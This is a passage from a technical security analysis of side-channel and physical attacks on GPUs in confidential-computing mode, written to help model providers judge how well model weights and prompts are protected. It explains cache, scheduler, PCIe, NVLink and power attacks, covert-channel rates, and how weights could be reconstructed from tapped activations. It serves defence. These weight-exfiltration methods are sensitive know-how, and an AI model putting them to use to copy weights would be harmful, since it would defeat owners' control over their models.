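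Such swapping is slow even without encryption. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured weights moving to a GPU at about 58 gigabytes per second in one set-up in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. At that rate, 68 gigabytes would take about 1.2 seconds. Confidential mode adds to the delay. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which switching between whole models took longer with the mode on. A provider therefore has two reasons to choose a GPU with enough memory for the whole model.

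Two kinds of swapping could also leak information about prompts. Some software keeps part of a mixture-of-experts model in CPU memory and fetches an expert (a block of weights) only when a token needs it. The choice of expert depends on the text, so the pattern of fetches would too. Other programs let unified memory fetch missing data automatically, and each fetch causes a memory fault. Gu and colleagues consider the visible fault pointer a low risk because faults are rare, but faults would not be rare in such a program.

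Song and colleagues tested whether a co-tenant on a different GPU could detect this kind of traffic. Their program repeatedly read its own buffer in the server's main memory and timed each read. The reads slowed when the victim's GPU was writing to memory through the same memory controller, so the length of the slowdown showed how long the model had been generating. When the researchers fixed the length of each answer, the inferred and true lengths had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 (1 is a perfect ordering) for all five models. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the models could stop on their own. On the three larger models, the attack produced a usable result in six of nine attempts.

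The program could sometimes also detect when the model refused a request, because refusals are often short. Its accuracy for one small model was 95.5%, averaged over refusals and answers. It failed on Mistral-7B, which rarely refused and gave full-length answers instead.

This attack reveals nothing about the layers. The slowdown came from data that the victim's GPU sent back to the CPU's memory, and the much larger flow of weights to the GPU had almost no effect. The victims ran as ordinary processes, not in confidential VMs, and the signal disappeared when the researchers sent transfers through a bounce buffer. The signal depends on how many different memory pages the victim's GPU writes to, and a bounce buffer has few because it is small and the driver reuses it. The attack would therefore probably fail against today's confidential GPUs, which use such a buffer. PCIe encryption could make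 the attack work again, because the GPU would write directly to many pages of the VM's memory.

### Which inferences researchers have demonstrated

| Inference | Evidence on a confidential GPU |
|---|---|
| When the driver sends management commands, and the type of some of them | Demonstrated on an H100, from plaintext headers in shared memory |
| Whether a small driver transfer is 4,096 bytes or much less | Timing difference measured on an H100, but not from the position of a hostile host |
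| The model's total size | Plausible, because encryption preserves length |
| The number and sizes of layers | Plausible if the program swaps layers or copies each matrix separately |
| The number of tokens in an answer, as seen by the host | Plausible from the rhythm of the messages |
| The length of an answer or a refusal, as seen by a co-tenant on another GPU | Demonstrated only without confidential VMs, and probably blocked by the bounce buffer |
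| The weights, from a recording of PCIe traffic | Demonstrated only on unencrypted traffic |

The plausible rows are mostly untested because Gu and colleagues studied the CUDA path with a small sample program, to see which keys and encryption functions CUDA called, and did not record the traffic of a language model. Someone with an H100 in confidential computing mode could test these rows by loading a model of known architecture and logging the size and time of every message in the bounce buffer.

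## Testing the attacks between programs that share a GPU

A program on the same GPU as a model can observe it more closely than the host can, because both use the same caches, memory and arithmetic units. Researchers have used such programs since 2018 to learn the size of a network's layers or to identify which model is running. None of their attacks works between customers on a correctly configured confidential GPU, because NVIDIA does not support sharing such a GPU between customers. The attacks would matter again if NVIDIA added that support, and some configurations already allow a second program to run on the GPU.

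Apart from the software-based vGPU, programs can share an ordinary NVIDIA GPU in three ways:

- **Time slicing**, the default, gives each program the whole GPU for a short turn.
- **Multi-Process Service (MPS)** runs several programs at once. It limits how much of the GPU each may use, but they share the caches and the memory bandwidth.
- **MIG** divides the chip into as many as seven partitions, each with its own processors, memory and portion of the main cache.

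### How a spy measures a victim

A spy program on a shared GPU cannot read the victim's memory, so it measures how the victim affects the spy's own work. In a cache attack such as Prime+Probe, the spy repeatedly fills a shared cache with its own data and times how long it takes to read that data again. Slow reads show when the victim used each part of the cache.

The same method works on the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), the GPU's store of recent address translations. In recent NVIDIA GPUs, one entry in the last-level TLB covers sixteen 64-kilobyte pages, or 1 megabyte, according to *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024). With pages of that size, a layer with 8,192 inputs, 8,192 outputs and two bytes per weight takes up 128 entries regardless of the values of its weights, so a spy could learn at most the layer's size.

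A spy can also measure how long it waits for its turn from the scheduler, which decides which program runs. The wait is longer when the victim's turn is longer.

A spy program that can read performance counters doesn't need a precise clock. It can use the counts for its own work, such as its cache misses, to measure how much the victim is interfering with it.

### Attacks that read the performance counters

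*Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated an attack on a neural network that used the GPU's performance counters, with the spy and the victim running together under MPS. The victim was a small training program from a standard benchmark. The spy ran a long series of short tasks on every processor of the GPU to compete with the victim for caches, memory and arithmetic units, and read the counters after each task.

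The researchers varied the victim's input layer between 64 and 65,536 neurons and trained a classifier to identify the layer's size from the counters, which it did with 88.6% precision. The attack recovered only the size of that layer, and the victim program was far simpler than a language model.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues used counters partly because they considered the usual cache attacks "virtually impossible" on a GPU, where thousands of threads use small caches at once. Other researchers later made such attacks work. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) lists several that recovered keystrokes, the websites a user visited, and an AES encryption key.

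Recovering a model's weights this way would be much harder than recovering an AES key. AES software often looks up table entries at positions that depend on the key, so the pattern of cache use reveals the key, but a dense layer reads all its weights in an order that does not depend on their values. Prompts are more exposed than weights, because a language model starts by looking up each token in a table at a position that depends on the token.

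NVIDIA responded to the 2018 attack by restricting the counters to privileged users. Wei and colleagues got around this in *Leaky DNN* (2020), which Kim and colleagues describe, by installing an older driver without the restriction. They could do this because an attacker who rents a virtual machine controls the driver inside it. They then inferred design settings of three networks, including the image-recognition model VGG16, while another virtual machine was training them on the same GPU.

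This workaround should fail on a confidential GPU, because the block on counters comes from hardware firewalls, which changing the driver does not remove. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) says that firewalls in the confidential mode block profiling tools such as Nsight Systems.

### An attack that times the scheduler

The attack by Kim and colleagues measures how long a victim uses the GPU by timing the spy's own program, without using counters or competing for a cache. They found that the GPU limits each program's turn to about 2 milliseconds. Their spy runs an empty loop slightly longer than that, so the GPU interrupts it to give the victim a turn. The spy's total time is then its own running time plus the victim's turn and some overhead. For example, a 2.5-millisecond loop took about 3.2 milliseconds when the victim used the GPU for 0.5 milliseconds and overhead took the other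 0.2 milliseconds.

The researchers recorded these times while a victim trained one of 20 image-recognition models, and trained a classifier to identify the model from them. They tested three consumer cards, the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090. The average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 94.4%. The score barely changed when the victim used different training images from those the attacker had used in preparation.

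Other programs on the GPU made the attack less reliable. With one to three of them running, the average score fell to 73.7%. In the worst case, where one ran during preparation and three during the attack, the score was 50.2%.

The attack, which the researchers call "model recovery", recovers only a name from a list of 20 published architectures. It reveals none of the weights, and it could not name a private architecture that was missing from the list. It also targeted training, which repeats the same steps many times, whereas a provider who sends a finished model to someone else's GPU usually only runs it.

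The attack fails against a confidential GPU mainly because another customer's program cannot take turns on it. The spy's clock is also unreliable there, since it was a CUDA function that NVIDIA's guide lists as "Inaccurate. Not recommended" in confidential mode. Kim and colleagues warn that a spy may find another clock, so this is not a reliable defence.

### Attacks across MIG partitions

MIG is meant to stop these attacks by giving each customer separate hardware, and Kim and colleagues recommend it as a defence against their own. But *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023), which worked out how NVIDIA's TLBs are organised, found that all the partitions still share the last-level TLB. A program in one partition can therefore displace the address translations of a program in another. The 2024 study of TLB design found that this slows programs in neighbouring partitions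 even in normal use.

The partitions also share the PCIe connection. In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues divided an A100, a data-centre GPU from the generation before Hopper, into seven partitions. They timed how long it took to copy data to one partition while data was also being copied to others. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of active partitions, because MIG does not reserve a share of the connection for each.

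The researchers turned this into a covert channel. A cooperating program in one partition copied data to send a 1 and paused to send a 0, while a receiver in another timed its own copies. They measured three settings:

| Speed (bits per second) | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 93 | 2.2% |
| 1,500 | 3.1% |
| 6,800 | 3.3% |

At the highest speed, sending a 140-gigabyte model would take more than five years, even without error correction. Sending a 256-bit key would take about 0.04 seconds, and a partner who already has the encrypted model needs only the key.

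Miao and colleagues also used a side channel to identify a language model that swapped some of its weights between CPU memory and the GPU. From another partition, the attacker queried NVIDIA's monitoring software every 20 milliseconds to see how much data was crossing the PCIe connection. A classifier trained on these readings identified the correct model out of 12 in 93.75% of cases, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

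The 12 models included BERT, GPT-2 and others that are tiny by current standards. Larger models would probably be at least as easy to tell apart if they swapped weights in and out of the GPU's memory, because they would produce more traffic. A model that fitted in the GPU's memory would produce little traffic for the attack to analyze.

The other attacks in *Veiled Pathways* used MPS. The researchers sent messages by varying the load on the GPU's video and image engines or the clock speed of its memory, but at no more than 2 bits per second. They also found that the image-decoding engine was less busy when the victim trained a more complex model, because the model spent longer on each image. This let them tell AlexNet and three versions of ResNet apart. A language model that processes only text does not use that engine.

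MIG's weaknesses are relevant to confidential computing because NVIDIA planned to combine the two. In *Behind Bars* (2026), Gu, Levine and colleagues note that NVIDIA documents MIG as a foundation of its confidential computing. (This Gu did not write the H100 study by IBM and Ohio State.) They present a side-channel attack on the partitioned cache itself that uses memory barriers, instructions that make a program wait until its earlier memory operations have taken effect.

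In Nertney's threat table of March 2023, NVIDIA marked side channels through the GPU's caches and TLB as mitigated. *Behind Bars* challenges the claim about caches where it depends on MIG. The table describes the H100, while the research on shared TLBs concerns the previous generation, so that research does not directly refute the claim about the TLB. NVIDIA may have changed the design since. A provider should ask for evidence of that change before trusting a partitioned GPU with weights.

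### Which attacks fail on a confidential GPU

Assigning a whole GPU to one VM removes the spy program that all these attacks depend on. A hostile host would find it very difficult to add its own, because it lacks the keys to the session that carries the GPU's commands. According to NVIDIA's guide, no one can restart that session without a reset that erases the GPU's data, so a host that took over the GPU would find the weights gone.

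| Attack | What it needs | On a correctly configured confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Layer size from counters (Naghibijouybari and colleagues) | A spy under MPS that can read counters | Does not carry over. NVIDIA doesn't support MPS, and the hardware disables the counters. |
| Network settings from counters (*Leaky DNN*) | A second VM on the GPU, with an old driver | Does not carry over. Only one VM has the GPU, and an old driver doesn't unlock the counters. |
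| Model name from the scheduler (Kim and colleagues) | A spy that takes turns with the victim | Does not carry over between customers. |
| Data sent through the shared TLB (Zhang and colleagues) | Programs in two MIG partitions | Does not carry over. NVIDIA doesn't support MIG. |
| Cache attack with memory barriers (Gu, Levine and colleagues) | A spy in another MIG partition | Does not carry over, for the same reason. |
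| Signals through media engines and memory clock (Miao and colleagues) | A spy under MPS | Does not carry over. |
| Covert channel and model name from PCIe traffic (Miao and colleagues) | Two MIG partitions on one PCIe connection | Does not carry over as tested, but whole GPUs can also compete for PCIe. |

These verdicts follow from the conditions of each attack. The researchers did not run the attacks against GPUs in confidential mode. *Behind Bars* may be an exception, because it concerns the partitions NVIDIA designed for that mode.

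### Whether NVIDIA supports partitioned confidential GPUs

The verdicts hold only as long as NVIDIA does not let programs share a GPU. Its guide from late 2025 lists both MIG and MPS as unsupported in its confidential modes. The profile for RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell cards also excludes vGPU.

| Generation | Sharing one confidential GPU between customers |
|---|---|
| Hopper | MIG and MPS unsupported as of late 2025 |
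| Blackwell | MIG and MPS unsupported as of late 2025, and vGPU unsupported on the RTX Pro 6000 |
| Rubin | Not covered by the 2025 guide |

NVIDIA may lift some of these restrictions. It wrote in its August 2025 release notes that MPS "might be enabled in a future release". Cloud providers have good reason to want shared confidential GPUs, because a customer with a small model leaves most of a large GPU unused. A weight owner should therefore check the documentation for the exact GPU and driver version, and require a whole GPU in the contract.

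If NVIDIA adds partitions, the published attacks are a reason to check whether the partitions share a TLB, whether activity in one affects memory barriers in another, and how the GPU divides its PCIe connection. vGPU would need the same checks, because researchers have already used TLBs to attack one virtual machine from another on a shared GPU.

### Other ways a second program can get in

Whole-GPU assignment keeps out other customers, but two programs in the same confidential VM can still share the GPU. NVIDIA's guide allows several CUDA contexts (the separate workspaces in which programs use the GPU) and lets processes share GPU memory in the single-GPU mode. A provider might run its model next to a customer's plug-in, with each in a separate container. The plug-in may not be able to read the weights directly, but it could try to time the scheduler or the caches. The confidential mode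 treats both programs as trusted because both are inside the protected area. A provider can avoid this risk by running only its own inference software on the GPU.

**DevTools mode** makes the counters available again. The 2018 attack would still need a spy program on the same GPU, but a provider should assume that anyone who can read the counters could learn about the model's layers without a spy. The counters would measure the model's own work, which reveals more than its effects on a spy program's work.

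A provider could use DevTools mode by mistake and not notice. In the full mode, the driver blocks work until a "ready" flag is set, normally by the attestation software. The release notes state that the flag is already set in DevTools mode, so the GPU accepts work immediately. The provider would have to rely on attestation to catch the mistake, since attestation fails in DevTools mode. A user in the VM can also set the flag by hand in the full mode, so a GPU that accepts work has not necessarily passed attestation.

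NVIDIA's August 2025 release added support for several confidential VMs on one Hopper server, each with its own GPU. Servers often connect several GPUs to the CPU through a shared PCIe switch. Two customers whose GPUs share a switch could slow each other's transfers, much as two partitions did on the A100. Encryption does not prevent this, because encrypted data uses as much bandwidth as plaintext.

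Miao and colleagues cite earlier covert channels that used PCIe congestion between virtual machines, so a channel between confidential VMs is plausible. An ordinary spy would learn less than it did in *Veiled Pathways* because it could not query the monitoring software about the victim's GPU, which belongs to another VM. It would have to infer the victim's traffic from delays in its own transfers. The provider can test the risk by running two confidential VMs behind the same switch and checking whether large transfers in one slow those in the other.

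## Testing the attacks on links between GPUs

Many models are too large for one GPU, so operators split them across several. For every token, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs. In large servers, NVLink usually runs through switch chips called NVSwitches.

Reading the content of traffic between GPUs could expose users' prompts and help an attacker copy the model. Encryption protects the content, but an attacker may still see the traffic's pattern, meaning how much data passes and when. The pattern can reveal the model's architecture but very little about its weights. Whether an attacker can see the pattern depends mostly on who else has a GPU on the same links.

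### What crosses NVLink when a model runs

Tensor parallelism, a common way to split a model within one server, gives each GPU a slice of every weight matrix. For each token, a GPU multiplies its inputs by its slice to get a partial sum, which is a list of numbers. The GPUs then exchange their partial sums and add them to get the full result. A typical layer of a language model has an attention part, which draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The GPUs usually exchange partial sums after each part, so twice per layer.

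Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each partial sum is a list of 8,192 numbers at two bytes each. The GPUs then make 160 exchanges per token, and each partial sum is about 16 kilobytes. Suppose also that each attention part has 151 million weights and each feed-forward part 705 million, which makes about 68 billion in total. If each of eight GPUs reads its eighth of the weights at 3 terabytes per second, the reading times are:

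- attention: 151 million × 2 bytes ÷ 8 ÷ 3 terabytes per second ≈ 13 microseconds
- feed-forward: 705 million × 2 bytes ÷ 8 ÷ 3 terabytes per second ≈ 59 microseconds

An observer who could time every exchange would see short and long gaps alternate 80 times for each token. The observer could work out the number of layers from the number of exchanges, the relative size of the two parts from the ratio of the gaps, and the length of the lists from the amount of data per exchange. Real gaps would be less regular, because attention takes longer as a conversation grows and each step has a fixed start-up time. As with the timing of a single layer, random weights would produce the same pattern as trained ones.

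The exchanges are larger and further apart while the model reads a prompt, because the GPUs process many tokens together. With a 1,000-token prompt, each partial sum grows to about 16 megabytes. If each GPU performs 500 trillion operations per second, the exchanges come about 0.2 milliseconds apart. An observer with a slow clock would therefore have a better chance with a long prompt than with the answer.

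Other ways of splitting a model produce different traffic. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a group of consecutive layers and passes its activations (the numbers a layer outputs for each token) to the next GPU. Eight GPUs make only seven transfers per token. The timing of these transfers reveals how long each group of layers takes to run, but not how many layers it contains.

Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs and sends each token's activations to the GPUs that hold the experts chosen for it. The pattern of busy links therefore reveals some information about the prompt, as it does when experts are fetched from CPU memory. When a server processes many users' tokens at once, the experts chosen for different users' tokens overlap and are harder to separate.

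The weights usually stay on the same GPU once the model has loaded. But they cross NVLink if the software loads the model onto one GPU and copies it to the others, or moves a heavily used expert to a less busy GPU. Some training methods also split each layer across GPUs and gather the pieces whenever the layer runs. A provider whose links are unencrypted should ensure each GPU receives its share of the weights over PCIe, which confidential computing does encrypt.

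### Attacks through another GPU's cache

*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) presented the first published attack between GPUs. The study used a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100 GPUs, in which one GPU can read another's memory over NVLink. It found that the GPU that owns the memory caches the data, even when another GPU requests it. A spy on one GPU can therefore reserve memory on the victim's GPU and use Prime+Probe on that GPU's main cache without running a program there.

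The researchers first used this as a covert channel. A cooperating program on the victim's GPU displaced the spy's data from the cache to send a 1 and did nothing to send a 0. The spy's reads took about 950 clock cycles for a 1 and 630 for a 0. With four groups of cache entries in use at once, the channel carried 3.95 megabytes per second with 1.3% of bits wrong. At that rate, sending a 140-gigabyte model would take about ten hours.

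The spy could also learn about programs that were not cooperating. It recorded which parts of the cache the victim used over time. In 99.91% of 7,200 tests, a classifier correctly identified from this record which of six NVIDIA sample programs was running. This was easier than telling two language models apart, because the programs were as different as matrix multiplication and option pricing.

Dutta and colleagues also tried the attack on a small neural network with one hidden layer, while it trained to recognise handwritten digits. They gave the hidden layer 64, 128, 256 or 512 neurons and counted the spy's cache misses:

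| Neurons in the hidden layer | Average cache misses |
|---|---|
| 64 | 5,653 |
| 128 | 6,846 |
| 256 | 8,744 |
| 512 | 10,197 |

The four sizes are easy to tell apart, but an eightfold increase in neurons multiplied the cache misses by only 1.8, so the attack might not distinguish layers of similar size. The researchers call this result preliminary, and they ran the attack on a machine where no other program was using the cache.

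### Attacks through contention on the link

Later attacks measured the link itself. *Beyond the Bridge* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues, 2024) used two NVLink-connected V100 GPUs, the generation after the P100. The sender copied 1.25 megabytes across the link to send a 1 and stayed idle to send a 0. The receiver, on the other GPU, repeatedly copied 256 bytes and timed each copy. A copy took 28,356 clock cycles when the link was free and 68,368 when the sender was using it. The channel was about 700 times slower than the cache channel, carrying 45.5 kilobits per second with 3.22% of bits wrong. Neither program needed special permissions.

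Zhang and colleagues then had a spy program time transfers over the link while the GPUs ran one of four molecular-dynamics programs. The four recordings looked different, but the researchers compared them only by eye and left automatic identification for later work.

*NVBleed* (2025) provides that identification. It covers the P100 and the V100, and exploits leaks from contention on the link and from NVLink counters, which record how much data has crossed each link. An ordinary user could read these counters on the machines in the study. The covert channel based on contention carried more than 70 kilobits per second with an error rate of 4.78%.

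In the side-channel tests, a classifier identified which of 18 scientific-computing and deep-learning applications was running, with an F1 score of up to 97.78%. In a second attack, the spy identified which character was being drawn by Blender, a 3D graphics program that can spread its work over several GPUs, with an F1 score of up to 91.56%. The second result is closer to what a provider should worry about, because the attack distinguished between different data processed by the same program.

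The Blender attack also worked between two virtual machines on Google Cloud, with F1 scores above 88%, which shows that a boundary between virtual machines doesn't stop this kind of leak. However, the researchers created both machines inside one instance they had rented, so the test doesn't show that Google would place two customers on the same links.

| Study | Hardware | Covert channel | Error rate | What the side channel identified |
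|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Eight P100s | 3.95 megabytes per second | 1.3% | Six sample programs, and four sizes of a hidden layer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two V100s | 45.5 kilobits per second | 3.22% | Four scientific programs, by eye |
| *NVBleed* | P100s and V100s | More than 70 kilobits per second | 4.78% | 18 applications, and characters drawn in Blender |

### Whether these attacks would reveal a language model's layers

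None of the three studies recovered the layers of a large language model. The channel in *Beyond the Bridge* carried one bit about every 22 microseconds, and a spy sampling at that rate would miss many of the 13-microsecond gaps in the example above. The spy would also have to detect much weaker signals, because the sender in the study copied about 80 times as much data to send each 1 as a 16-kilobyte partial sum contains.

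When a model processes a 1,000-token prompt, each partial sum is about 13 times larger than the copy in the study, and the spy could take about nine samples between exchanges. Counting the layers therefore looks feasible on a V100. It would be harder on current hardware, because a faster link carries the same amount of data in less time. NVIDIA gives the speed of Blackwell's NVLink as 1.8 terabytes per second, about 11 times the 160 gigabytes per second that Dutta and colleagues give for a P100.

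None of the three studies tested confidential mode, which their hardware does not have. They also did not test NVSwitch, which most current multi-GPU servers use.

The cache attack needs permission to reserve memory on the victim's GPU. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list communication between GPUs as unsupported when each confidential VM has a single GPU, so that GPU exchanges no data with others. If one VM has several GPUs, a spy program would have to run inside that VM.

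Confidential computing mode is less certain to block the NVLink counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the performance counters it disables as measuring the code running on the GPU, so a provider should check whether it also disables the counters that measure link traffic.

### Hopper leaves the content readable

An attacker who can tap NVLink on a Hopper server may not need a side channel, because Protected PCIe, the only mode in which several Hopper GPUs can serve one confidential VM, does not encrypt traffic between the GPUs. When NVIDIA announced the mode, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to "improve performance."

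A user on NVIDIA's developer forum asked whether a physical attack could compromise this traffic. The reply, in the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirmed that it could and described the mode as "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security". It also listed some practical obstacles:

- NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to get an analyser that can decode it.
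- The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach the analyser.
- The attachment may disturb the signal enough to slow the system or corrupt data, which the user might notice.

These obstacles would stop a technician with ordinary test equipment, but whether they would stop another attacker depends on that person's resources and skill. The descriptions in the reply include "probably" and "I assume", so they are informed opinion rather than test results. An operator who owns several identical servers could practise on one that holds no customer's model. The third obstacle helps only if the provider monitors the system for errors and treats them as a possible sign of tampering.

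The attacker would mainly record activations and partial sums. With both the inputs and outputs of a single weight matrix, the attacker could solve for the weights using ordinary algebra. A matrix with 8,192 inputs would require 8,192 sufficiently different tokens, which a server can process in seconds. Tensor parallelism makes this harder because the GPUs exchange results only after at least two matrices with a non-linear step between them. The attacker would therefore have to train a copy of each part of each layer on its recorded inputs and outputs. This would take much more work than solving equations, but probably much less than imitating the whole model from its answers, since the attacker can train each small part separately.

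Recorded activations also contain information about users' prompts. An attacker who already has a copy of the model can run candidate prompts through it and look for matching activations. This applies to open models that a company runs on its customers' data.

According to NVIDIA's announcement, the attestation report for Protected PCIe covers both the GPUs and the switches, but it would not reveal an analyser on the board between them.

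### Blackwell hides the content but not the pattern

Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic with dedicated circuits. According to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the encrypted link is nearly as fast as the unencrypted one. An attacker with an analyser would therefore record ciphertext, which prevents attacks on the traffic's content.

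Encryption at full speed leaves the traffic pattern almost unchanged, because the GPUs still make two exchanges per layer with the same gaps between them. To hide the pattern, the GPUs would have to send dummy data during the gaps or make exchanges of a fixed size at fixed times. NVIDIA does not advertise either. As on PCIe, encryption does not stop a spy that measures contention.

Buyers also need to check that their software supports the feature. Nertney and Mandakolathur described confidential VMs with up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month listed a temporary limit of one GPU per VM. One user in the forum thread started a VM with eight GPUs before this was supported, and NVLink did not appear. The thread later includes a report of eight B200 GPUs working with encrypted NVLink under driver version 590. NVIDIA now lists the feature for its HGX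 B200 and B300 servers, and its post on performance confirms this.

NVIDIA advertises that its NVLink Switch chips can speed up exchanges between GPUs using SHARP, in which the switch itself adds up numbers from several GPUs. A switch cannot add numbers encrypted with AES-GCM. Either it must decrypt them first, which would require it to hold keys and be inside the protected area, or the GPUs must do the adding themselves. A provider should ask NVIDIA which of these applies and whether the attestation report covers the switches on Blackwell.

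### Who else could be on the links

A spy that measures contention needs a GPU on the same links as the victim, so the way the operator divides the GPUs matters more than encryption does:

| Configuration | Content on NVLink | Another customer on the links or switches |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU per confidential VM | No traffic between GPUs | Not relevant |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Plaintext | No |
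| Blackwell, all eight GPUs in one VM | Encrypted | No |
| Blackwell, fewer than eight GPUs in a VM | Encrypted | Possible, through the switches |
| Rubin, rack of 72 GPUs | Probably encrypted | Depends on whether the operator divides the rack |

Protected PCIe is the clearest case because NVIDIA supports it only when one VM gets all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches. No other tenant shares the links, and the host does not control the switches. Hopper has the weaker protection against someone with physical access, but this strict layout rules out the three published attacks between customers.

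A customer's plug-in inside the VM could still observe the links from one of the eight GPUs. Protected PCIe does not support the usual CUDA method for processes to share GPU memory, which rules out one convenient method of attack, but the plug-in could still copy data between its own GPUs and time the copies.

### Smaller groups of Blackwell GPUs

Blackwell allows "up to eight" GPUs per VM, so an operator might split an eight-GPU server between two customers, with four GPUs each. Each GPU in such a server has its own links to the switches, so the two customers' traffic would meet only inside the switch chips. The P100 and V100 machines in the published attacks instead had direct links between GPUs. A well-designed switch should carry both customers' traffic at full speed, and the spy would then measure nothing. The three studies do not show whether NVIDIA's switches achieve this under heavy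 load.

NVIDIA has addressed sharing only indirectly. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) attacked the GH200, which joins an NVIDIA CPU and a Hopper GPU through a version of NVLink. A spy in one MIG partition timed the transfer of its own data from the CPU's memory to the GPU's. The delays depended on what the victim was doing in another partition, so the spy could use them to identify language models with around 90% accuracy and estimate the number of tokens a model had processed with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

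The attack does not apply to a confidential GPU, because it relies on MIG and on a driver that both customers share. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, NVIDIA did not consider the finding a security issue, partly because the leak was coarse and partly because NVLink "is not shared across untrusted tenants". The researchers objected that their attack does not require the two customers to share NVLink.

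NVIDIA's statement offers limited reassurance because it isn't a rule that operators have to follow. The release notes for NVIDIA's 580 driver describe a "Multi-tenancy NVLink Partition Mode", which is the default, so the company expects different customers to have GPUs in the same NVLink network. The two statements are compatible if "not shared" means that each link carries only one customer's traffic, while the switches may carry traffic from several. In the default mode, a GPU has to reset before it moves to another partition. The reset should keep the next customer from finding the previous one's data, but it doesn't affect contention between partitions running at the same time.

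The operator may also be able to observe the links through the switches. A switch needs the size and destination of the data it forwards, even when it cannot read the data itself. On Hopper, the VM controls the switches. In their passage on Blackwell's multi-GPU mode, Nertney and Mandakolathur mention only that the GPUs are assigned to the VM. If the host still controls the switches in that mode, it might be able to read traffic counts for each link without a spy program or a precise clock. Counts read once a second would show how busy the model is, but timing individual layers would require readings every few microseconds.

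### Rack-scale systems

Larger systems put more GPUs on the same switches. NVIDIA's NVL72 design joins 72 Blackwell GPUs in one NVLink network. Few customers need all 72 for one model, so operators have a good reason to divide the rack. However, the Blackwell version of the rack uses NVIDIA's Grace CPUs, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential computing requires an Intel or AMD CPU. A model on such a rack may therefore not have the protections described for eight-GPU servers.

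The next generation is meant to change this. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that NVIDIA announced confidential computing for a whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at the CES trade show in January 2026, and that partners would offer it in the second half of the year. *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, an article by the NVIDIA reseller WWT, calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment (a protected area that the hardware isolates from the host). Such an area would have to include the links between the GPUs, so NVLink encryption is likely.

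If one customer's protected area covers all 72 GPUs, no other customer uses the switches. If an operator can divide a rack into several protected areas, customers would share switches on a larger scale than in an eight-GPU server, and a spy might have dozens of possible victims. The description of Rubin as a rack-scale environment fits either arrangement, so a provider needs the operator to state in writing how the rack is divided.

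## Testing the power and electromagnetic attacks

Like timing and traffic, power draw and electromagnetic emissions can reveal the size and order of a model's layers. They can also reveal the values of its weights, which timing and traffic cannot. Researchers have used these signals to reconstruct the architecture of models on consumer GPUs, even through a wall, and to recover several thousand weights from small NVIDIA boards. None of these experiments used an H100, a B200 or any GPU in confidential mode. Confidential mode does nothing to stop such measurements, so the risk depends on how much harder they are to take on a data-centre GPU.

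### Why power depends on the numbers

A chip stores a number as a row of bits and draws extra current whenever a bit switches between 0 and 1. Overwriting 0000 with 0001 switches one bit, while overwriting it with 1111 switches four and draws slightly more current. Both take the same time because the chip writes all the bits in one clock cycle, so the weights of a dense layer can affect its power draw but not its running time. A changing current also produces a magnetic field and radio waves, so an antenna can pick up much of what a current probe would.

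Attackers predict how data affects the current by counting bits. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of 1s in it, which roughly predicts the current when the value crosses a bus. The Hamming distance is the number of bits that change when one value replaces another. It suits registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a chip is working on.

### How correlation analysis finds a weight

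A single recording is too noisy to show a few bits switching, so in correlation analysis the attacker records many runs of the model on known inputs and then tests every possible value of one weight. For each value, the attacker predicts how many bits would switch with each input and calculates the correlation between these predictions and the recordings. A correlation coefficient of 1 means a perfect match, and one around 0 means no relationship.

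Suppose an empty register receives the product of an unknown weight and a known input:

| Known input | Recorded power (arbitrary units) | Bits that switch if the weight is 3 | Bits that switch if the weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 10.8 | 3 | 3 |

The predictions for a weight of 3 correlate with the recordings at 0.98, and those for 5 at −0.13, so 3 is the better guess. A weight of 6 would fit equally well, because doubling a binary number only shifts its bits. The attacker can distinguish 3 from 6 by including the next addition, where the number of bits that switch also depends on the sum already in the register.

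Real attacks test hundreds or thousands of candidates against up to millions of recordings. The number of recordings the attacker needs grows with the square of the noise, so if noise makes the correlation ten times weaker, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many recordings.

The attacker also has to know the model's architecture, its inputs and the order in which the chip adds up the products. A GPU computes a long sum in steps, each adding the products for one or a few weights. Once the attacker knows the earlier weights, the next partial sum depends only on the new ones. A step that adds the product for one 8-bit weight leaves 256 candidates to test, but a step that covers four weights leaves 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

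### Architecture from a power cable

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) recovered a model's architecture with a $3 magnetic sensor. They placed the sensor within a few millimetres of the GPU's power cable and sent the model one batch of inputs. They needed to know the size of the inputs but not their content.

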